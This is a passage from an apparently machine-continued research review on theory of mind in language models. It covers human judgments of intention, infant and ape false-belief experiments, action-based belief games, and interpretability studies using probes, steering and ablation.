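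When people judged wrongness, the person's belief explained 62% of the variation between versions of a story, her desire explained 21% and the outcome explained 3%. For blame, the figures were 50%, 13% and 22%. People evidently used all three, but weighted them differently depending on the question. Comparing a model with people on wrongness alone could therefore fail to show that the model ignores outcomes, since people nearly ignore them too.

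*Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* reports average permissibility ratings for all four kinds of story in the simpler design, with higher numbers meaning more permissible: 5.86 for neutral acts, 3.48 for accidental harm, 2.32 for attempted harm and 1.29 for successful harm. An innocent intention raised the rating by about 2.9 points on average, and a harmless outcome by about 1.7. People judged failed poisoners more harshly than those who poisoned someone by accident. Harm also lowered the rating more when the intention was innocent (2.4 points) than when the person meant harm (1.0 points). *Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms* found the same kind of interaction in another group.

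These outcome effects don't show that people misread intentions, since someone can be sure that Grace meant no harm and still think she should have checked the jar. Asking about the intention directly, as in the coffee example, is a better test of how well a system reads it. But Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, point out that people sometimes reason backwards from an outcome to the state of mind behind it. Cushman also cites research by Joshua Knobe suggesting that people are more willing to call a foreseen effect intentional if it is bad than if it is good. People therefore probably wouldn't score a perfect 100 and 0 on the coffee stories either, so a model's scores would be hard to interpret without human scores for comparison.

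### What language models' judgements follow

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) used ten stories in which an action did both harm and good. The harm was either a means to the good or a side effect of it, and either avoidable or unavoidable. People were more likely to say that the agent intended the harm if it was an avoidable means. GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's intention ratings correlated positively with people's. The two models agreed less about intention (a correlation of 0.30) than about whether the act was permissible (0.63), but ten stories are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this difference.

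*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow et al., 2025) separates what people try to do from what they accomplish. A strong person who barely tries can push a box as hard as a weak person who strains at it. When judging who deserved responsibility or reward for a joint task, people considered how hard each person tried and could have tried. The judgments of three language models depended mostly on how much force each person contributed. Force is closer than effort to the visible result and further from the intention. However, dividing a reward according to contributions is a defensible policy, so the models may still have correctly identified who was trying harder.

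In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked about motives directly. In their story, a physician learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five models rated the physician's character and possible motives from 1 to 6. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

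| Respondents | Moral character | Wish to help others | Hostile or competitive motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

DeepSeek-V3's character ratings changed in almost the same way as people's, but its ratings of motive were quite different. People thought a physician who spoke up was a better person, but no more eager to help others and somewhat more likely to be acting out of hostility. All five models rated the physician as both better and more eager to help.

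A system that judged the act to be good and inferred good motives from that would give answers like these. The coffee stories are meant to detect this kind of inference. Wu and Dreher don't claim to know the cause, but suggest that training or the models' use of the rating scale could have contributed. Their story never says why the physician spoke up, so people's ratings can't serve as the correct answers. The results show more clearly that the models fail to match people's ratings than that they can't recognise a motive. Stating the physician's motive in half the stories, and hinting at it in the rest, would help to distinguish the two.

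### Unwilling adults and trick blindfolds

Researchers can test whether infants respond to intentions by keeping an outcome the same and changing the intention behind it. In a 2005 study by Tanya Behne and colleagues, an adult passed toys across a table to infants. Sometimes she was unwilling to give up a toy and, for example, held it out and then teasingly pulled it back. At other times she was unable to, for example because she dropped it. Infants aged nine months and older showed more impatience when she was unwilling, by reaching for the toy or looking away, but six-month-olds did not.

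The infant got no toy in either case, so a rule such as "fuss when the toy doesn't come" cannot explain the different reactions. No one in the study had a false belief, so it tests a grasp of purpose that false-belief stories leave out. But an adult who teases moves differently from one who fumbles, and infants might have learned to protest when a hand pulls back. Behne and colleagues had the adult be unwilling or unable in several ways, which makes a single rule of this kind less plausible. Infants could still have learned a longer list of such rules, which is the general problem that Penn and Povinelli raised about animals.

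The trick-blindfold experiment by Senju and colleagues controls better for surface patterns. Some infants had learned that a blindfold was opaque and others that it was see-through, and both groups then watched the same woman wear a similar one. A rule about anything visible in that scene, such as the direction of her face or the cloth over her eyes, would lead both groups to expect the same thing. The infants could tell whether she could see only from their own experience with the blindfold.

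In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues adapted the idea for chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes first became familiar with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some learned that it was opaque, and others that they could see through it from close up. They then watched a film in which a man stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object he wanted. The apes that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look towards the place where the man had last seen the object, as if they expected him to reach there.

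This excludes rules learned by watching others behave around barriers, since the apes had never seen anyone use this one. It doesn't exclude every rule based on their own experience. An ape might have learned that the solid barrier blocks the straight line between eyes and objects, and expect others to go where an object was when that line was last clear. Such an ape would be close to having a minimal theory of mind, even if it had no idea what seeing is like or what a belief is. Both experiments also rely on anticipatory looking, which other laboratories have had trouble reproducing in infants.

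A language model usually receives its "own experience" as text, so telling it that it once wore a see-through blindfold is much like telling it how the blindfold works. A closer equivalent would use a model that can act. The model could try an unfamiliar file viewer, which hides certain lines for some models but not for others, and then predict what another agent using the same viewer knows.

### Predicting others and adapting to them

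Someone who can predict what another person will do may still fail to act on that prediction. In a 2025 position paper, *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*, Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to respond sensibly to those predictions. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. A player who predicts rock shows literal theory of mind, but must then play paper to show functional theory of mind. The open models they tested could often predict what their partners would do but struggled to respond well, even when those partners were very simple.

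Story questions test only prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that an assistant needs to adapt to the person it is dealing with, so success on these questions reveals little about how useful it is. But a system could also fail to adapt because it plans poorly or isn't trying to score points. To show that a system can use its predictions to adapt, we need evidence that its actions improve because its predictions do.

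Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, measured both in a 150-round game between an employee and an employer. In each round, the employee chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect. Models and 67 people played the employee against a program that adapted to what they seemed to expect. The models chose their moves directly in one condition, while in another they predicted the employer's choice and the best reply to that prediction became their move.

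| Model | Points per round, choosing directly | Points per round, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

Predicting the employer's move first helped all three models, although only GPT-4.1 predicted well. Gemini gained eight points per round even though its predictions were less accurate than chance. The likely reason is that the employer exploited habits. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more points, so a model could score higher by becoming less predictable, without understanding the employer. Points alone are therefore poor evidence that a player is modelling its opponent.

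GPT-5, which reasons before answering, scored 26.6 points without being told to predict, about as many as people. It also played a version of rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, so that it couldn't rely on familiar text about the game. Its opponents ranged from simple to sophisticated, and GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each and outperformed people. Changing the opponent is, in a sense, an answer-changing alteration, because a move that beats one opponent can lose to another.

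### A game of asking and telling

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, turned the false-belief story into a team game. The model is in a room with a teammate and one or two opponents, who put objects in containers, move them, and come and go. The model is then told which player must name the contents of a container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model may tell someone what a container holds or ask someone, each for a half-point penalty, or it may pass.

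When a teammate has to answer, the model should tell her about the switch if she left before someone switched the objects, and pass if she saw it happen. If an opponent is mistaken, the model should pass or lie to him. The scenarios are balanced so that a model that always did the same thing would be right half the time.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people he recruited from online groups interested in AI alignment. The people did well on every task, which shows that the game is playable but is weak evidence of how people in general would do. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task if they had to act immediately. Some newer ones matched the people at judging what others knew, but not at recognising that they themselves might have missed something. When models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect on every task.

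Two further versions help show where models that acted immediately had difficulty. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. In the other, he kept the story but asked questions with one-word answers instead of requiring an action.

| Task | Acting on the story | Acting on a list of who knows what | Answering questions about the story |
|---|---|---|---|
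| Does the teammate know? | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Is the teammate's belief true or false? | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |
| Does the model itself know? | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |

The models could follow the rules, since they acted well once they had the list. The figures for true and false beliefs could reflect a large gap between knowing and doing, or they could reflect an assumption that anyone who left the room is mistaken. The question with the 99.7% score was always about a teammate who was mistaken. In the action task, the teammate was sometimes right despite having left the room, for instance because someone had moved the object and then put it back. Models often told her the answer anyway. A model that assumed anyone who had left was mistaken would answer the questions correctly but waste half a point telling a teammate who was already right. The same assumption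 would explain many of the errors on altered stories.

Another control counts against such a simple rule, at least for the models that did well at judging their teammate. Adding irrelevant events to the story made little difference to these models, but adding changes in what the players knew or believed lowered their scores. We would expect this if the models were updating a record of each player's beliefs and sometimes making mistakes.

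The failure of self-knowledge is harder to interpret. When the model leaves others alone with the container, Ackerman counts asking the teammate as correct. Asking guarantees a net score of 0.5, while the expected score for passing equals the probability that nobody has touched the container since. A model that thinks this is more likely than not does better to pass, which Ackerman counts as an error. This incentive can't fully explain the failure, because models also did badly when he asked them about their own knowledge in words. But they may also have treated the scenario as a complete account of events, as a reader of a story normally would, despite the instruction that players don't hear about what happens while they are outside. The results show that these models often failed to apply that rule to themselves. Tests in other settings would be needed to establish a more general inability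 to represent their own ignorance.

### Producing beliefs in others

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model has to make someone hold a particular belief. For example, it might have to make Liam believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. The model can't tell him anything, but it can send people in and out of rooms and move objects. It could let Liam see the clock in the cupboard, send him out and then take the clock away. Other goals are nested, such as making Olivia wrongly believe that Liam believes something.

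Six models attempted 600 tasks. Forty people who had passed two simple examples each did fifteen of the tasks by dragging characters around a screen. Each task also had a matching story with questions, which allowed a comparison between acting and answering. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks involving false beliefs, calculated from Slater and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
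|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions best but achieved only a third of the goals, which supports the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind. A researcher who used only stories would have ranked it above GPT-5. People did significantly worse than GPT-5, did not differ significantly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did significantly better than every other model.

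The gap may partly reflect planning, because the model has to satisfy all its goals at once but can answer questions one at a time. Goals involving only true beliefs are a partial control, since they also require moving people and objects. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about six times as high on these goals as on goals with false beliefs. But true-belief goals are also easier to plan, because no one has to miss an event.

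GPT-5 failed the questions on 74 tasks that it completed by acting, and failed to complete 62 tasks whose questions it answered correctly. If acting and answering depended on the same ability, we would expect it to fail at both on the same tasks more often. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at tasks that require acting. Chance errors may also have contributed, since GPT-5 failed about a fifth of the tasks of each kind.

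Slater and colleagues also set each task in five places, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. This alteration preserves the correct answers, because the setting doesn't affect how beliefs form. They conclude that the models were more sensitive to context than people. On false-belief tasks, GPT-5's success rate varied between settings with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, compared with two for people. But with 88 such tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a spread of four points, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 relied on surface wording.

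### Which shortcuts survive

The rule that explained GPT-3.5's answers, that people look where they left things, would not help a system much in these games. The system would have to know whether to speak, to whom, and what to move before the other person returns. Memorising the correct answers to a few published stories wouldn't help much either, because the right action changes with the teams, the costs and the goal. Success in these games is therefore better evidence than success on Ullman's stories that a system has some general way of tracking what others know.

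A system could still succeed with more complicated rules. In Slater and colleagues' rooms, it can give a character a false belief by showing her the object, sending her out and moving it. It could learn these steps without representing what she thinks, and they always work there because the characters obey every instruction and never grow suspicious. Nested goals require more steps, but they don't necessarily require the system to represent beliefs.

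The action tests also reveal much less about intention than about belief. In Ackerman's game, the model learns who will cooperate from the team list. In the game played by Sohail and colleagues, the points determine what the employer wants. The characters in Slater and colleagues' test don't want anything. A system could do well on all of these tests and still be unable to tell an accident from an attempted poisoning.

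One test would put the model in charge of Grace's kitchen. The model is told what the label on her jar said, that she believed it, and what the powder actually was. It can then correct the label, keep Grace away from the coffee, do both, or do neither.

| Story | Label | Powder | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | sugar | sugar | Neither |
| Accidental harm | sugar | poison | Correct the label |
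| Attempted harm | poison | sugar | Correct the label and keep Grace away |
| Intended harm | poison | poison | Keep Grace away |

A system that judged Grace only by the outcome would ban her after an accident and let her carry on after a failed poisoning. A system that banned anyone who picked up a jar labelled "poison" would get all four stories right, so the test would need another version in which Grace puts the powder in a rat trap. She would have the same belief about the jar, but no intention of harming Tom.

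## Evidence from inside language models

When a model answers that Sam believes a transparent bag of popcorn contains chocolate, it may have failed to infer that she thinks the bag holds popcorn, or it may have inferred this and still answered from the label. The first is much stronger evidence against a theory of mind, but the answer alone doesn't show which happened. Researchers can try to find out by examining the model's internals, at least if its developers have made it openly available. The same methods can help show whether a correct answer came from a shortcut, and they are the most direct way to test for computation-matching.

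### Probes and steering

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. To find out what the activations contain, researchers use a linear probe. They run the model on many stories, label each story with the fact they are interested in, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations:

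p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. If the formula also works on new stories, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

A probe can't show that the model uses this information. Researchers test that with activation steering. While the model is running, they shift its activations in the direction given by the probe's weights and see whether the answer changes.

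In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods on two small open models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The story says either that Noor sees the swap or that she doesn't. The researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained one probe to predict whether it was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

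A linear probe could detect whether the statement was true from many of Mistral-7B's attention heads. Most heads carried no detectable information about Noor's view, but for a group in the middle layers the probe was right about it more than 80% of the time. Her view depends on both what the statement says and whether she saw the swap. A linear probe can't combine the two by itself, so the model must already have combined them.

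The researchers then steered the models towards the state in which Noor believes something false. The table shows how often each model chose the right belief.

| Model | Noor is mistaken | Noor is right | Both versions of a story correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

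Steering in random directions or along the direction for Noor's view alone had little effect. Mistral-7B's improvement suggests that it had information about her view but usually answered according to the facts instead. The evidence from DeepSeek-7B is weaker because the model answered both versions of a story correctly about as often as before. Steering may just have made it more likely to treat characters as mistaken.

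### How a model looks up a belief

Probes show where information is, but not how the model arrives at an answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced that process in three larger models (Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B). In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the correct answer is "beer". For the cup, it is "unknown", unless the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions.

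The researchers found that the models work roughly as follows:

1. The model marks Bob as the first character and Carla as the second, and marks the containers and drinks in the same way.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the marks for Bob and the bottle together with the mark for the first drink. This ties the character, the object and its contents together.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model carries their marks to the end of the text. It looks back for the place where it stored the same pair and retrieves the mark for the first drink.
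4. It uses that mark to look back again and fetch the word "beer".
5. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model gives that sentence a mark too. It later uses this mark to retrieve information about Carla, which lets it answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes is in her cup.

Prakash and colleagues use the term "lookback" for a step in which the model goes back to information from earlier in the text. The model first stores a reference to where the information is, then retrieves it only when a question requires it.

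To test this account, the researchers copied activations from one story into another. Suppose the story receiving the activations has beer as its first drink and coffee as its second, and the right answer is "coffee". In the story they come from, the right answer is "tea", its first drink. If the copied activations contain the word itself, the model should now answer "tea". If they contain only the mark for the first drink, it should answer "beer", which is not the right answer to either story.

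Both predictions held in Llama-3-70B, at different depths. Copying the activations at the final word from layers 34 to 52 consistently made the model answer "beer", while copying them from layers after 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 cases. The model evidently identifies which drink to name before it retrieves the name. A memorised link between particular words wouldn't explain the "beer" answers.

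The test of seeing used two stories, one in which Bob couldn't observe Carla and one in which he could. Copying the sentence about observing from the second story into the first changed the answer in layers 10 to 23. Copying the question worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, only copying both changed the answer, as one would expect if a mark in the question has to match a mark in the sentence.

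These experiments show that the models use a general procedure on the stories, but the task is not demanding. The prompt stated that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, so the models did not have to infer the link between seeing and believing, which GPT-4 often missed in the SCALPEL experiments. The stories also contain no false beliefs. Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no idea, so the models could succeed by tracking only knowledge and ignorance.

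Prakash and colleagues ran some of the tests on BigToM, the set of stories that includes Noor's, where characters can be mistaken. Llama-3-70B went through similar steps in similar layers, but it encoded the marks in different parts of its activations, so a tool built to find them in one set of stories might miss them in the other. The method also reached a limit when the researchers added a third character. All three models could still answer when nobody saw anybody else, but none answered consistently when the story said who could observe whom.

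### Keeping belief apart from fact

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used stories in which a character can be wrong. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The task is to name the colour Carol thinks the cup is. Changing which painter she saw reverses the right answer, and Mistral-7B and two versions of Qwen2.5 reversed their answers in about 99% of cases. The researchers also varied the order of the events, so repeating the last colour wouldn't work.

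This alteration changes the correct answer with only a few words, and the models handled it almost perfectly. But unlike a story about a transparent bag, the altered story states outright what Carol saw.

The researchers also compared beliefs that the model had to infer with beliefs that the text stated, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue". In most of the models, a part of the activations that controlled answers about one kind of belief also largely controlled answers about the other. If the same is true of the models that fail Ullman's stories, their errors may come from inferring what Sam saw rather than from using the resulting belief.

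Steele and colleagues studied how models keep beliefs apart from facts, using passages that gave both, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They identified a "slot" that holds a colour and a "router" that operates at the end of the question and selects whether the model gives the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour.

Changing the slot affected answers about the facts nearly as much as answers about beliefs, so the slot doesn't mark a colour as merely believed. Changing the router switched the answer between blue and red in every case, even though the researchers had taken the replacement from a passage about a different object and colour. They were therefore not just inserting a new answer. Removing the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B reduced the model's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, which shows that the model depends on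 this router in normal use.

The same study shows why a successful probe can mislead. In one model, a probe at the colour words identified with perfect accuracy whether each word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the slot at those words that controlled the answer did not reflect this distinction, and the router made the selection later. A researcher with only the probe result might have wrongly concluded that the model keeps belief and reality apart at those words.

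### Damaging the model

If a model has machinery for reasoning about beliefs, damaging that machinery should impair the reasoning and leave other abilities mostly intact. Wu, Guo and colleagues (*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, 2025) looked for such machinery among the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They estimated which parameters most affected answers to false-belief stories and their true-belief controls, excluded those that mattered most for ordinary text, and replaced the rest of this group with an average value.

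Wu and colleagues found that changing 0.005% or less of a model's parameters, when those parameters were selected rather than random, lowered most models' theory-of-mind scores. Random changes did not. Qwen2.5-7B's average on the stories from Kosinski's 2024 study fell from 67% to 43%. But they reported results for whichever amount of change lowered the scores most, which exaggerates the effect.

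Damaging these parameters also made most of the models worse at repeating a passage and answering general questions, so the parameters were not specific to theory of mind. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to the way these models keep track of word positions, which a model needs in order to follow stories about who moved what. They found no such set of parameters in Jamba, which doesn't track positions the same way.

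The averages also obscure changes in opposite directions. After the damage, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B improved from 88% to 96% when the character had a false belief about a mislabelled container, but fell from 41% to 17% when the container was open and the character could see inside. If tested only on false beliefs about containers, the damaged model would have seemed better at theory of mind.

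A follow-up, *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), describes an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models. In one set of questions, a person held a belief that conflicted with the facts, such as James thinking the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. When the system disabled one attention head in Pythia-1B, a small open model, accuracy about what people believed fell from 86% to 34%, while accuracy about the facts stayed at 71%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy about the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about beliefs to 100%.

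Wang and colleagues propose that separate processes for belief and fact interfere with each other, so the wrong one sometimes determines the output even though the model has the right answer available. A simpler possible explanation for the perfect score is that disabling the three heads left a model that merely repeats "Los Angeles" from the prompt. Such a model would get every question about James's belief right and the question about the real location wrong.

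### Whether this amounts to representing belief

The record that links Bob to the bottle and the beer looks much like a registration in Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind, so a model could store such records without representing Bob as thinking anything.

Steele and colleagues found signs that one model represents more than registrations. The part of its activations that controlled answers about what Anna thinks also controlled answers about what Anna thinks Ben thinks, and registrations can't be nested in this way. But they also report, from a companion paper, that models use the same kind of slot and router for fiction, counterfactual situations and other times. The mechanism may therefore represent what is true according to some source, such as a person or a painting.

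Unlike a painting, a belief, together with a person's desires, guides what she does. Steele and colleagues didn't ask models to predict actions, and they take no position on whether what they found counts as belief. Zhu and colleagues used belief questions to find a direction in Mistral-7B. Steering the model along that direction raised its accuracy at predicting what mistaken characters would do from 30% to 40%. The information about belief therefore had some influence on predictions of action, though the model was still usually wrong.

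Success with one kind of story also doesn't reliably predict success with another. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, Llama-3.1-8B scored 88% with stories about a container's contents, but between 57% and 65% with stories about a moved object, where its answers depended heavily on which location the story mentioned first. A mechanism that researchers map using the first kind of story might play no part in how the model handles the second.

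These studies provide very little evidence about intention. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes for beliefs, using stories that state what the character wants. Prakash and colleagues' characters want only to complete an order. Researchers could train a probe for intention on the stories about Grace and Tom's coffee, including the version with the rat trap so that they wouldn't mistake a probe for her belief about the powder for one for intention. They could then steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether its answers changed about what Grace meant to do, but not about what was in the jar.

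### The same tests on altered stories

The most informative experiment for the robustness criterion would apply these methods to stories that a model gets wrong. None of these studies did this with Ullman's alterations. Prakash and colleagues ran their main tests on opaque-container stories that the models had got right. In Steele and colleagues' main experiments, the stories state either what the character believes or what she saw. Zhu and colleagues steered models that were making mistakes, but they used BigToM, whose stories state whether the character saw the change.

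Llama 3 70B would be a good model to use because Prakash and colleagues have already mapped its lookbacks and it often failed on Nickel and colleagues' stories with transparent containers.

The experiment could compare two versions of the transparent bag story. In the plain version, Sam reads the label, and the model wrongly answers "chocolate". The second version adds that she looks at the bag and recognises what is inside, which should lead the model to answer "popcorn". Researchers would first confirm that the model uses lookbacks in the second version. They could then copy activations between the two versions and look for one of three results.

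| What goes wrong in the plain version | What the interventions would show | What the error would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism doesn't engage | Swapping the marks stored at "popcorn" and "chocolate" has no effect on the answer | The answer comes from somewhere else, perhaps a shortcut |
| It engages but retrieves the wrong food | Swapping the marks reverses the answer, and copying in the information about what Sam recognised corrects it | The model tracks what Sam thinks but misses what she saw |
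| It retrieves the right food, but a later step overrides it | The middle layers already point to "popcorn", and disabling a later component restores that answer | The model represents Sam's belief but doesn't use it |

The first result would support Ullman's reading of the failures, and the third would mean they are errors of performance. *Understanding Large Language Models* attributes many errors on altered stories to the models' limited grasp of the physical world, and says that the models can still represent beliefs. This explanation predicts the second result, but so does the view that inferring what Sam knows from what she can see is part of theory of mind. Researchers could distinguish between the two by copying in only the information that the bag is see-through, or only the information that Sam recognised the popcorn, and checking which corrects the answer.

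The third result would need a further control. Sam's belief about a transparent bag is true, so activations that point to "popcorn" might represent only the bag's contents. Researchers could add to the story a brother who is in another room and is told only what the label says. If the model represents beliefs, its middle layers should point to "popcorn" when the question is about Sam and to "chocolate" when it is about her brother.
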